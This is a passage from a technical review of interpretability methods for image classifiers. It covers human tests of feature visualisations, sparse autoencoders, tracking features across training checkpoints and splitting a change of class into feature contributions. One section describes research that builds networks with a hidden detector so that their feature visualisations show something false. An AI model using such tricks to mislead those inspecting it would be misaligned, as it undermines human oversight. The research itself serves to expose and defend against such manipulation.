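The article gives examples but doesn't measure whether its pictures describe the channels correctly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict a channel's response. In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly or very weakly, then tried to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or real photographs.

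The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people had the same outcome, and experience with neural networks made no significant difference. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for real ones. This condition is closer to how people see feature visualisations in practice, because many published figures show only one picture per channel.

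Borowski and colleagues defend testing on real images, though this may seem to give real references an unfair advantage. They argue that people usually want an explanation in order to understand how a network handles real images, which is certainly true of the old car. The test was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range.

The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a channel to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test of this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated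 the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to eyes and not to whole dog faces should do well.

The synthetic images helped very little. Crowdworkers got 67% right with them and 60% with no reference images. Real photographs, mixtures of real and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch all gave scores of 66% to 67%. Choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. The two lead researchers, who also took the test, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. The patches were all the same size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have lowered all the scores.

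These two experiments used a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine models, with more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. Real images helped more than synthetic ones in every model for which the study had both. People scored about 80% with real images, whatever the model's size or training data, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Scores dropped sharply when the test photographs activated the unit less extremely. This is a serious limitation for the old car example, because its activations may well lie in the middle of a channel's range.

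Synthetic images became noticeably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although they were still less helpful than real photographs. So the quality of synthetic images depends on both the network and the method.

### Visualisations that mislead

A feature visualisation can also completely misrepresent a network's behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this by building networks designed to produce misleading visualisations. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, a unit responds to feathers as before. During feature visualisation, the same unit instead copies another unit that responds to doughnuts. The resulting picture shows a doughnut, even though the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

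Replacing the pictures for the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different trick gave all 512 units of a layer nearly the same picture without changing accuracy. It worked because synthetic images produce much larger activations than photographs, so extra weights could stay inactive for every photograph and determine the picture during visualisation.

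People are unlikely to tamper with their own CIFAR-10 classifier, so results from an unmodified network matter more here. Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs of a class and the synthetic image for that class. They scored the similarity of the activations in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to synthetic cats as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested only synthetic images for output classes, made with the 2017 method, so images for hidden channels might score higher or lower.

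They also proved that, without strong knowledge about a unit, no method of interpreting the images with its lowest and highest activations can guarantee a smaller error on other images than always guessing the midpoint, because many different functions share the same extremes. For example, if a unit's activations range from 0 to 10, guessing 5 for every other image is never off by more than 5, and no such method can guarantee better. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions.

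The theorem concerns guarantees, so the pictures can still carry information about real networks. Participants who scored 82% were clearly learning something from them. But a picture of an upright truck front doesn't show whether the channel responds to the old car, or why. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence, including real images. They add that real images are not a complete safeguard, since explanations based on them can also be manipulated.

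### Replies and improved methods

*Feature Visualization* describes the 2017 method as one building block among several. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that a feature can be a useful way of thinking about a network even if it is an imperfect detector. Its mistakes can also be informative. An imperfect detector is good enough for suggesting explanations, but a developer who wants to attribute a particular error to a particular feature needs to know how that feature behaves on the image where the error occurred.

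*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses this need more directly by starting the optimisation from a real photograph instead of noise and strengthening the chosen feature in it. The result resembles both the photograph and the feature, so it can show what the feature responds to in that picture, and where. Applied to the old car, the method might exaggerate the upright radiator or the pattern of the road. The paper also reports that the network processes the altered images much as it processes natural images, which Geirhos and colleagues found was not true of the older pictures.

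Other methods try to produce more natural images from scratch. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which again treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave and changes only how the waves line up, which determines where edges and shapes appear. This prevents the search from filling the image with fine ripples and extends feature visualisation to larger and newer networks.

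Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, choose real images to which the unit responds and record how the activations in earlier layers are distributed. They then optimise a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising the unit's activation. To avoid copying irrelevant background, such as the grass in a photograph of a bird, they weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit.

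The images are much easier to recognise. In tests on ResNet-50, CLIP, a separate image model, identified the intended class in 67% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than those of competing methods, and their free descriptions were closer to the correct class. However, these tasks compared synthetic methods only with one another, not with real photographs. VITAL's pictures also resemble real images partly by design, because the method uses real images as references. This brings back some of the original difficulty, since if most of the reference cars are modern and glossy, only the relevance weights can keep the gloss out of the picture.

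### Sparse autoencoders

When a unit responds to a mixture of things, better pictures of it don't help. *Feature Visualization* suggested that neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding networks, but it had no good way to choose better directions. Random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons. Much recent work finds directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a long list, or dictionary.

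For a convolutional layer, let $a$ be the list of activations at one position. The encoder turns it into a longer list of feature activations $h$, and the decoder uses these to reconstruct $a$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A common loss for training the two matrices is

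$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most of the $h_j$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training usually fixes the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

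Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 2.2 and 1.6, and the dictionary has three directions: "car" at (0.6, 0.8), "dog" at (1, 0) and "wheel" at (0, 1). Two units of car plus one of dog reconstruct the activations exactly, since $2 \times 0.6 + 1 = 2.2$ and $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. Using 2.2 units of dog and 1.6 of wheel also works, but the total is 3.8 instead of 3, so the loss is lower for car and dog. An SAE can separate features that the network stores in superposition because its dictionary can hold more features than the layer has neurons, in this case three features for two neurons.

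An SAE also has the advantage over matrix factorisation of learning one dictionary from a large set of images, so the same "wheel" feature is available for old cars, modern cars and trucks.

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied an SAE to the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures. This part divides an image into patches and describes each patch with 1,024 activations, which the SAE expanded into 32,768 features. In one example, the model answered that an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting. Some features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and when the researchers set those features to zero, the answer changed to standing. In another, the model described an optical illusion as a duck, although features for rabbits were also active. Weakening the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features changed the description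 to a rabbit.

This is stronger evidence than a picture or an attribution because changing the features changed the output, but it comes from a few chosen cases and doesn't show how often the method works. Lim and colleagues say practical uses of SAEs are still at an early stage, but point to work from 2025 on blood-cell images, biased datasets and how vision models adapt to new tasks.

SAEs have several weaknesses. Their features can overlap or form hierarchies, such as "vehicle", "car" and "old car". Lim and colleagues found that a concept may therefore reappear through a related feature after one is removed, so they look for whole groups to remove. Researchers also usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which can mislead them just as it can when they name neurons. And the reconstruction is never perfect. If the missing part, $a - \hat{a}$, contains whatever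 made the network classify the old car as Truck, no feature in the list will account for it. One check is to feed $\hat{a}$ back into the network in place of $a$ and see whether it still classifies the car as Truck.

Retraining the SAE can also change the dictionary. Many sets of directions give nearly the same loss, and the random starting weights affect which set training reaches. One run might learn a single feature for upright fronts, while another splits it into one for lorries and one for old cars. Among recent technical improvements, Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Fel and colleagues that aims to learn more stable dictionaries for large vision models.

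### Only one checkpoint at a time

The tools described so far analyze a network with fixed weights. Applied at epoch 20, they might show that a feature for upright fronts is active for the old car and raises its Truck score, but not whether that feature already existed at epoch 10, when the network still classified the car correctly.

Repeating the analysis at epoch 10 gives a second description, but it is hard to compare with the first. Channel 17 may have changed from responding to wheels to responding to upright fronts. Matrix factorisation would produce new groups, and a new SAE would have a new dictionary with its features in a different order (crosscoders are meant to avoid this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints). The pictures are also hard to compare, because feature visualisation starts from random noise and its settings may suit one set of weights better than another.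 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had this problem when comparing different models, and adjusted the settings for each one so that the pictures activated the units to a comparable degree.

A simple control is to run the whole analysis twice on the same checkpoint with different random seeds. Any difference between the results comes from the method, because the network hasn't changed. A difference between epochs 10 and 20 has to be clearly larger than the difference between the two runs before it counts as something the network learned.

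## Matching features between checkpoints in image networks

The obvious way to follow a feature is to look at the same channel, say channel 7, at epoch 10 and again at epoch 50. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network they trained on ImageNet for 70 epochs. For a random selection of channels, they displayed the part of a training image that activated each channel most strongly at each of eight checkpoints. In the lower layers these pictures settled within a few epochs, but in the upper layers they took 40 to 50. Some pictures changed abruptly between checkpoints because a different training image now activated the channel most strongly. A tiny change in the weights can cause such a jump when two images activate the channel almost equally, so a jump doesn't necessarily mean that the channel changed much.

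A channel can also change what it detects during training. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) names channels by comparing where they are active with the outlines of labelled objects, textures and other concepts. In an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) that was learning to recognise places, one channel went from detecting roads to detecting cars, and another from roads to aeroplanes. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) describes a neuron that first detected dark backgrounds, then dark-eyed circles, and then heads with a dark eye.

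Channels often come to respond to different concepts when a network is trained on a new task. In the 2017 work, an ImageNet network learned to recognise places instead of objects, and only 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer still responded to the same concept afterwards. One channel switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often looked alike in shape, texture or colour, so it isn't always clear whether a channel learned a new feature or responded to something like white, feathery texture both before and after.

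A feature also doesn't have to stay in one channel. When the same researchers used a random rotation to mix a layer's channels, the number of distinct concepts that single channels detected fell by 80%. But when they retrained the layers above a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. Training could therefore spread a feature over several channels, split it in two or move it to another layer, and this might not be visible in the predictions.

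With sparse autoencoders, a researcher can either use one dictionary for every checkpoint or train a new one each time and match their features.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Using a single dictionary takes three steps:

1. Choose a reference checkpoint, such as epoch 50, and train an SAE on one layer's activations.
2. Run a fixed set of images through the network at every other checkpoint and save the activations of the same layer.
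3. Feed these into the same SAE without retraining it, and compare each feature's activations with those at epoch 50.

Feature 7 is now the same direction at every checkpoint, so no matching is needed. But the network may have used a different direction for the same thing at an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a wheel produces activations of (0, 1) at epoch 10 and (1, 0) at epoch 50. The wheel feature in the epoch 50 dictionary depends only on the first neuron, which is zero for wheels at epoch 10, so the feature seems to have appeared later than it did. The dictionary also omits any feature that the network lost before epoch 50.

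Fitting a new readout at each checkpoint makes it possible to match a feature even when its direction has changed. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 after 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. For each earlier epoch they fitted linear probes, weighted sums of the activations chosen to best predict a feature's final values. In the two-neuron example, a probe at epoch 10 would put its weight on the second neuron, so its output would track wheels. Features that needed more of the network's layers to compute, such as whiskers and insect legs, tended to become readable later in training than simple ones such as colours (correlation close to 0.5).

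A successful probe shows that the information was present, but not that the network was using it. At epoch 10, for example, a probe might detect wheels by combining round edges with dark patches, even if no later layer combined them that way. Like the fixed dictionary, probes for final features also can't find a feature that existed only early in training.

### One dictionary per checkpoint

The alternative is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match features by how they respond to the same images. Each feature then has an activation profile, a list with one activation per image. For two profiles $a$ and $b$, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

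$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages. Suppose feature A comes from the dictionary for epoch 10, and features 1 and 2 from the one for epoch 50:

| Image | Early feature A | Later feature 1 | Later feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lorry | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Old car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Modern saloon | 4 | 4 | 1 |
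| Modern sports car | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tipper truck | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The formula gives $24/\sqrt{22 \times 27.2} = 0.98$ for A and 1, and $-12/\sqrt{22 \times 13.2} = -0.70$ for A and 2. Feature 1 is therefore the match, and finding it did not require the numbering of the dictionaries.

Matching more features requires a rule for choosing pairs. Best-match assignment gives each early feature the later feature it correlates with most, and several early features may share a partner. One-to-one assignment allows no sharing and picks the pairs with the highest total correlation. The two rules give different pairs if the early dictionary has a second modern-car feature, B, with activations (0, 1, 5, 4, 0). B correlates at 0.90 with feature 1 and at −0.65 with feature 2. Best-match assignment pairs both A and B with feature 1. One-to-one assignment pairs A with feature 1 and B with feature 2, even though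 feature 2 responds to trucks, because the total correlation of 0.34 is higher than the 0.20 from swapping them.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared the two rules on image networks trained from different random starting weights. They suggest that bad one-to-one pairs arise when one network uses, say, six channels for faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Best match avoids this, but it still gives every feature a partner, even features that have disappeared. One remedy is to require a minimum score. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), a study of text models, accepts a match only at 0.5 or above. Picking the highest of several hundred correlations also favours those that are high by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) therefore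 chooses the matches on one set of images and scores them on another.

Neither rule handles splits well. Suppose an early feature for upright fronts responds to the box lorry and the old car, (4, 4, 0, 0, 0), and later becomes two features, (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) for lorries and (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) for old cars. Each new feature correlates with the original at only 0.61, although the two add up to it exactly.

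### Dictionaries that disagree about the same network

A feature might lack a match between epochs 10 and 50 because the SAEs differ, not because the network changed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) retrained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. They paired the features one to one and measured the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For one common type of SAE on DINOv2, a widely used pretrained image network, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the features survive a change of seed, but many mediocre matches could also produce an average of 0.5.

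Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network's output. In each of three settings, Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer, paired their features by direction, and removed each feature of a pair in turn. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in output was at most half the size of the first change. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 where the SAEs had a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed.

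Feature splitting explains little of this. Li also replaced each feature with a fitted combination of all the features in the other dictionary, but in the middle layer of DINOv2 this raised the number of features that passed only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

The experiment supports comparing activations as well as directions. On fresh images, a rule based on directions alone wrongly predicted the outcome for 56 to 81 pairs per setting, while a rule that compared what the two features added to the layer's activations on real images was wrong for 27 to 42. However, both features in each pair came from the same network. Between checkpoints, the network's own directions may change, so a low similarity of direction is even weaker evidence that two features differ.

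Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, the archetypal SAE, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations or to lie close to one. Their dictionaries agreed much better across seeds. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that these dictionaries all had the same values before training. In a test on DINOv2 with pictures of rabbits, the average mismatch between two runs was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starting values, 0.24 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.07 for ordinary SAEs with the shared starting values.

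If each checkpoint's dictionary were started from the previous one to preserve the feature numbering, some of the continuity between epochs 10 and 50 would come from the starting values. Training a few of the dictionaries from random starts as well would show how much.

### Features that move between layers

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, combine a fixed dictionary with separate ones. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer transformer, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 300 epochs, to 72.55% accuracy. The network has a vector for each image patch and another, called the CLS token, that collects information about the whole image. For each layer at each sampled checkpoint, Järve and colleagues trained an SAE that expanded the CLS token's 192 activations into 960 features. They used 100,000 images to train the SAEs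 and another 50,000 to compare features.

Let $A$ be the layer and checkpoint where a feature $k$ comes from, and $B$ any other layer and checkpoint. The similarity score is

$$r_k^{A \to B} = \max\Bigl(\rho\bigl(z_k^{A}, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\bigr),\; \max_j \rho\bigl(z_k^{A}, z_j^{B}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $z_k^A$ is the feature's activation profile at $A$, $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ is its profile when $A$'s dictionary is applied to the activations at $B$, $z_j^B$ is the profile of feature $j$ in $B$'s own dictionary, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. For the five vehicles, the rank correlation would be 1.00 instead of 0.98 for the good match and −0.79 instead of −0.70 for the bad one.

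Taking the higher score lets each method find matches that the other misses. The separate dictionary can find a feature whose direction has changed, and the fixed dictionary can find a feature that the second SAE failed to learn. This rule doesn't protect against false matches, because a misleadingly high score from either method becomes the final score.

Repeating this for all layers and sampled epochs gives each feature a grid of scores. Järve and colleagues define migration as a change in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect, and measure it as follows:

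1. Set negative scores to zero, then keep only scores above half of the feature's highest score outside the reference point.
2. For each epoch, take a weighted average of the remaining layers' numbers (0 to 11), with more weight for higher scores. This is the feature's centre.
3. Compare the centre in the first 5% of the epochs where the feature is active with the centre in the last 5%. The change is its drift.

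If a feature's centre moves from layer 8 to layer 5.5, its drift is −2.5. A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer in either direction. A stable feature drifts by less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its weighted active life within one layer of its main layer. Features spread over many layers form a separate group.

Few features moved to deeper layers, never more than 4% from any starting point. More moved to earlier layers, mostly in the first part of training, and the average drift reached about −2.5 layers at its strongest. On a simpler dataset with ten broad classes, features also tended to move to earlier layers, but those that moved came mainly from later layers instead of early ones. More features became stable in deep layers than in shallow ones, and they did so sooner. Many features from the early layers lasted a long time without being stable.

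This result and Zeiler and Fergus's finding that the lower layers settle first could both hold, although they seem to contradict each other. Zeiler and Fergus looked at what a given channel in a convolutional network detected, while Järve and colleagues measured whether a feature in a transformer stayed near one layer. An edge detector could settle in the first few epochs and still become readable in other layers later.

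Earlier work by Fel and colleagues parallels the drift in the ResNet-50. They extracted new features at each epoch and found that the most important 1% became readable at earlier layers as training went on, which they compare to sedimentation. However, the most important features may not have been the same ones at every epoch. Fel and colleagues also warn that linear probes may overestimate how complex features are early in training.

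Järve and colleagues also sorted features by the classes of the images that activated them. A feature counts as class-specific if its normalised activation for its second-strongest class is less than half that for its strongest. Superclass features respond to two to ten classes that share a parent in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

| Epoch | Class-specific | Superclass | Other | Total | Class-specific share |
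|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 | 1,406 | 33% |

The later totals are larger than one 960-feature dictionary, so they must include features from more than one layer. Most of the rise in the class-specific share came in the first 100 epochs. The counts cover different sets of features at different epochs, so they do not show how many individual features changed from general to class-specific. A feature's type had no visible connection to its migration.

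The most serious limit is that Järve and colleagues didn't repeat the training with other seeds, for either the transformer or the SAEs, which they say stronger claims would require. Because dictionaries trained on the same network can differ a lot, some features that seem to vanish or move may only be ones that the next SAE didn't learn. The SAEs also reconstructed deep layers less well, especially late in training. If this made matches harder to find there, it could shift a feature's apparent centre towards earlier layers, but they didn't test for this.

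The method covers only features that a linear readout can detect, so a feature present in a layer in some other form may seem to be missing. It also leaves out the image patches, where a small detail might be visible even if it is missing from the CLS token. The cut-offs for "stable" and "migrating" are partly a matter of judgement.

### Training with sparse features from the start

A network whose own features are sparse doesn't need a separate dictionary. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built sparsity into CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to match pictures with their captions. They widened the final layer to 55,296 features and set negative activations to zero. Training then made the features sparse without an SAE's reconstruction loss. In the sparser of their two large models, an average input activated 0.47% of the features. This model averaged 75.1% accuracy on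 six standard image classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but was worse at finding the right picture for a caption.

The features are also easier to name, because most respond to both words and pictures. Qin and colleagues looked up the words and images that activated each feature most after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. One feature first responded to red fruit and various creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses as well. Another first responded to a mixture of sports pictures, then to football, and finally to Lionel Messi.

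Even here, a feature's meaning can change while its number stays the same. Feature 40397 first represented goatees, then the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally the footballer David Beckham. When it switched to Beckham, another feature began to represent Gosling. Someone following feature 40397 would conclude that the network had replaced Gosling with Beckham, whereas matching by activation profile should show that the Gosling feature had moved to a different number. Features therefore still need to be matched between checkpoints, even though sparse training removes the disagreement between dictionaries.

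These histories are selected examples, and Qin and colleagues do not report how many features changed meaning. They leave open whether such changes reflect something the model learned or only noise. Five checkpoints are too few to show whether Gosling's move was gradual or sudden. The approach also requires training a new network, so it can't explain the history of an existing one. The developer, for instance, would have to retrain the CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch with a different final layer, and the new network might treat the old cars differently.

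### The missing link to single examples

Neither Järve and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues connect their features to changes in the predicted class of individual images. Even a good match between features would not establish that connection, because it summarises the response to many images at once. Early feature A and later feature 1 have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 even though the activation for the old car doubled from 1 to 2, because the correlation depends only on how the images rank. If the feature's weight on the Auto logit is 0.7 at both checkpoints, the doubling raises the old car's Auto score by 0.7, which would have been enough to return the car to Auto when its margin was −0.4.

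A study like that of Järve and colleagues already collects most of the data needed to link training histories to features. To compute the profiles, they ran 50,000 labelled images through the network at every sampled checkpoint. Saving the logits from the same runs would give a class trajectory for every image, alongside the activations of the features that might explain it.

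## Splitting a change of class into contributions from features

In the last layer of a classifier, connecting a change of class to features takes only arithmetic. Each logit is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, the bias, so the difference between two logits is a weighted sum too. Let $h_j$ be the activation of feature $j$ for an old car, and $w_j$ its weight on the Auto logit minus its weight on the Truck logit. Then

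$$s = z_{\text{Auto}} - z_{\text{Truck}} = \sum_j h_j w_j + b,$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two biases. A positive $s$ puts Auto ahead of Truck. The pair of classes should stay the same at both checkpoints. The margin can switch from one rival to another, say from Ship to Truck, and then its change mixes two different sums.

### An exact split for the last layer

Write 1 for the earlier checkpoint and 2 for the later one. One feature's contribution changes by

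$$h_2 w_2 - h_1 w_1 = (h_2 - h_1)\,\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} + (w_2 - w_1)\,\frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}.$$

This is exact, because the mixed products $h_1 w_2$ and $h_2 w_1$ cancel when you multiply out the right-hand side. The first term is the change in activation times the average weight: the network responds differently to the picture. The second is the change in weight times the average activation: the response counts for more or less than before. With $\Delta$ for a change and a bar for an average, the whole change in the score is

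$$\Delta s = \sum_j \bigl(\Delta h_j\,\bar w_j + \Delta w_j\,\bar h_j\bigr) + \Delta b.$$

In this invented example, an old car has three features, and the bias stays at zero. The car's score falls from 0.60 to −1.45, so the network's prediction changes from Auto to Truck.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Due to activation | Due to weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
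| Modern body | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 1.5 | −0.38 | +0.33 | −0.05 |
| Boxy body | 1.0 → 2.0 | −0.2 → −0.9 | −0.55 | −1.05 | −1.60 |
| Sum | | | −0.93 | −1.12 | −2.05 |

In this example, the car switched from Auto to Truck because of the boxy feature, which became more active for this car and also came to count more strongly towards Truck. If that feature's contribution had stayed at −0.20, the late score would have been 0.15 and the car would still be an Auto. The network did learn to favour modern cars, as guessed, but that doesn't explain the switch. The weight of the modern-body feature rose from 0.4 to 1.5, which would add 3.3 to the score of a modern car with a steady activation of 3.0. The old car hardly activated the feature at either checkpoint, so the change in that feature's contribution lowered its score by only 0.05.

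A missing feature can explain why an old car scores lower than a modern one, but not why the old car's own score fell. For the modern-body feature to cause the fall, the old car would have to activate it early in training and much less later. If its activation fell from 2.0 to 0.2 while the weight rose from 0.8 to 1.0, the feature's contribution to the score would change by −1.40, with −1.62 due to activation and +0.22 due to weight. This would suggest that a feature for cars in general had narrowed to modern ones.

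### How much of the split is a matter of choice

Each total in the last column is the feature's attribution at the later checkpoint minus its attribution at the earlier one, so it doesn't depend on any convention. The way the previous two columns split that total does. If the boxy feature's activation changes first, at the old weight, it accounts for −0.20 and the weight for −1.40. If the weight changes first, the activation accounts for −0.90 and the weight for −0.70.

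In *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022) average over the possible orders, which gives the formula above for a weighted sum. The average is a Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. They prove that the shares add up to the whole change and that anything that stayed the same gets a share of zero. Their case study explains changes in people's earnings in the US between 1976 and 1982 and doesn't involve images.

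The order matters less when checkpoints are closer together. Adding a checkpoint halfway, where the boxy feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of −0.55, shrinks the gap between the two orders from 0.70 to 0.35.

Another reason to look at the totals first is that a network can rescale a feature without changing its effect. If the wheel activation doubled from 2.0 to 4.0 and its weight halved from 0.3 to 0.15, the split would give +0.45 for activation and −0.45 for weight. Both terms are substantial, but they cancel, so the output stays the same.

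When the features come from a sparse autoencoder, the sum needs one more term. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, $e$ the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and $u$ the last layer's Auto weights minus its Truck weights. Then $w_j = u \cdot d_j$, and the change becomes

$$\Delta s = \sum_j \bigl(\Delta h_j\,\bar w_j + \Delta w_j\,\bar h_j\bigr) + \Delta(u \cdot e) + \Delta b.$$

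*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a similar remainder for a language model, using two candidate words instead of two classes. Its dictionary decomposes the output weights instead of the activations. In one example, the true margin was 4.31 logits, the contributions added up to 0.04 more than that, and the part outside the dictionary was 0.09.

A small remainder doesn't show that the features are the right ones. If each checkpoint has its own dictionary, researchers must first match features across checkpoints, for instance by their activation profiles. If they mistakenly pair an early wheel feature with a late boxy-body feature, the contributions still add up perfectly. The contribution of a late feature with no early match can be included as a total, but it can't be split because there is no early weight.

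### Layers further back

For an earlier hidden layer, the score is no longer a weighted sum of the activations. Call the layer's activations for the car $a$, and call everything after that layer $g$, so that $s = g(a)$. Both change during training. To separate them, run the later layers from each checkpoint on the activations from each checkpoint, four runs in all. The shares are then

$$\text{activations: } \tfrac12\bigl[g_1(a_2) - g_1(a_1)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g_2(a_2) - g_2(a_1)\bigr],$$

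$$\text{later layers: } \tfrac12\bigl[g_2(a_1) - g_1(a_1)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g_2(a_2) - g_1(a_2)\bigr].$$

The invented car can illustrate this too, with the last layer as $g$:

| | Early weights | Late weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early activations | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Late activations | 0.24 | −1.45 |

Neither change alone is enough to switch the car's class to Truck. The new activations alone lower the score by 0.36 and the new weights alone lower it by 0.55, for a combined 0.91 of the total fall of 2.05. The remaining 1.14 appears only when both change, because the boxy feature became both more active and more damaging to the score. The averages are −0.93 for the activations and −1.12 for the weights, as in the first table.

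*Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) uses the same separation to prove a limit on forgetting events. An example can go from right to wrong only if the drop in margin caused by the new classifier, plus the largest drop that the movement of the activations could cause, is at least as big as the old margin. The new weights reduce this car's margin of 0.60 by 0.55, so the activations had to move far enough to reduce it by at least another 0.05. The theorem gives the minimum distance the activations moved, but not which features changed.

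Knowing which side changed also suggests how to repair the classification. Putting the early last layer back onto the late network would return this car to Auto, with a score of 0.24. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in models trained on tasks one after another, retraining only the output layer recovered much of what the models had apparently forgotten.

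Splitting the activation share among individual features takes far more computation in a hidden layer than in the last one. Each feature adds another swap, and the swaps can interact. With 32 channels plus the later layers, there are $2^{33}$ combinations of swaps, or about 8.6 billion. For more than about 30 inputs, Budhathoki and colleagues estimate the shares from a random sample of the combinations.

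Most of these combinations are networks that never existed, which can distort the result. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examined why a component's influence on the output changed between public checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B. It divided the weights into those before the component, the component's own, and everything else, mostly the layers after it, then ran all eight mixtures of old and new weights. Swapping one group at a time left a discrepancy equal to 38% of the attributed change. Shapley values average over all eight mixtures, which always removes this discrepancy.

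The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, compared with 35% for the earlier weights and 44% for the rest. These figures describe a component's general influence on the output, not the class of one example, but they are a reason not to assume that a feature's effect changed because the feature itself did.

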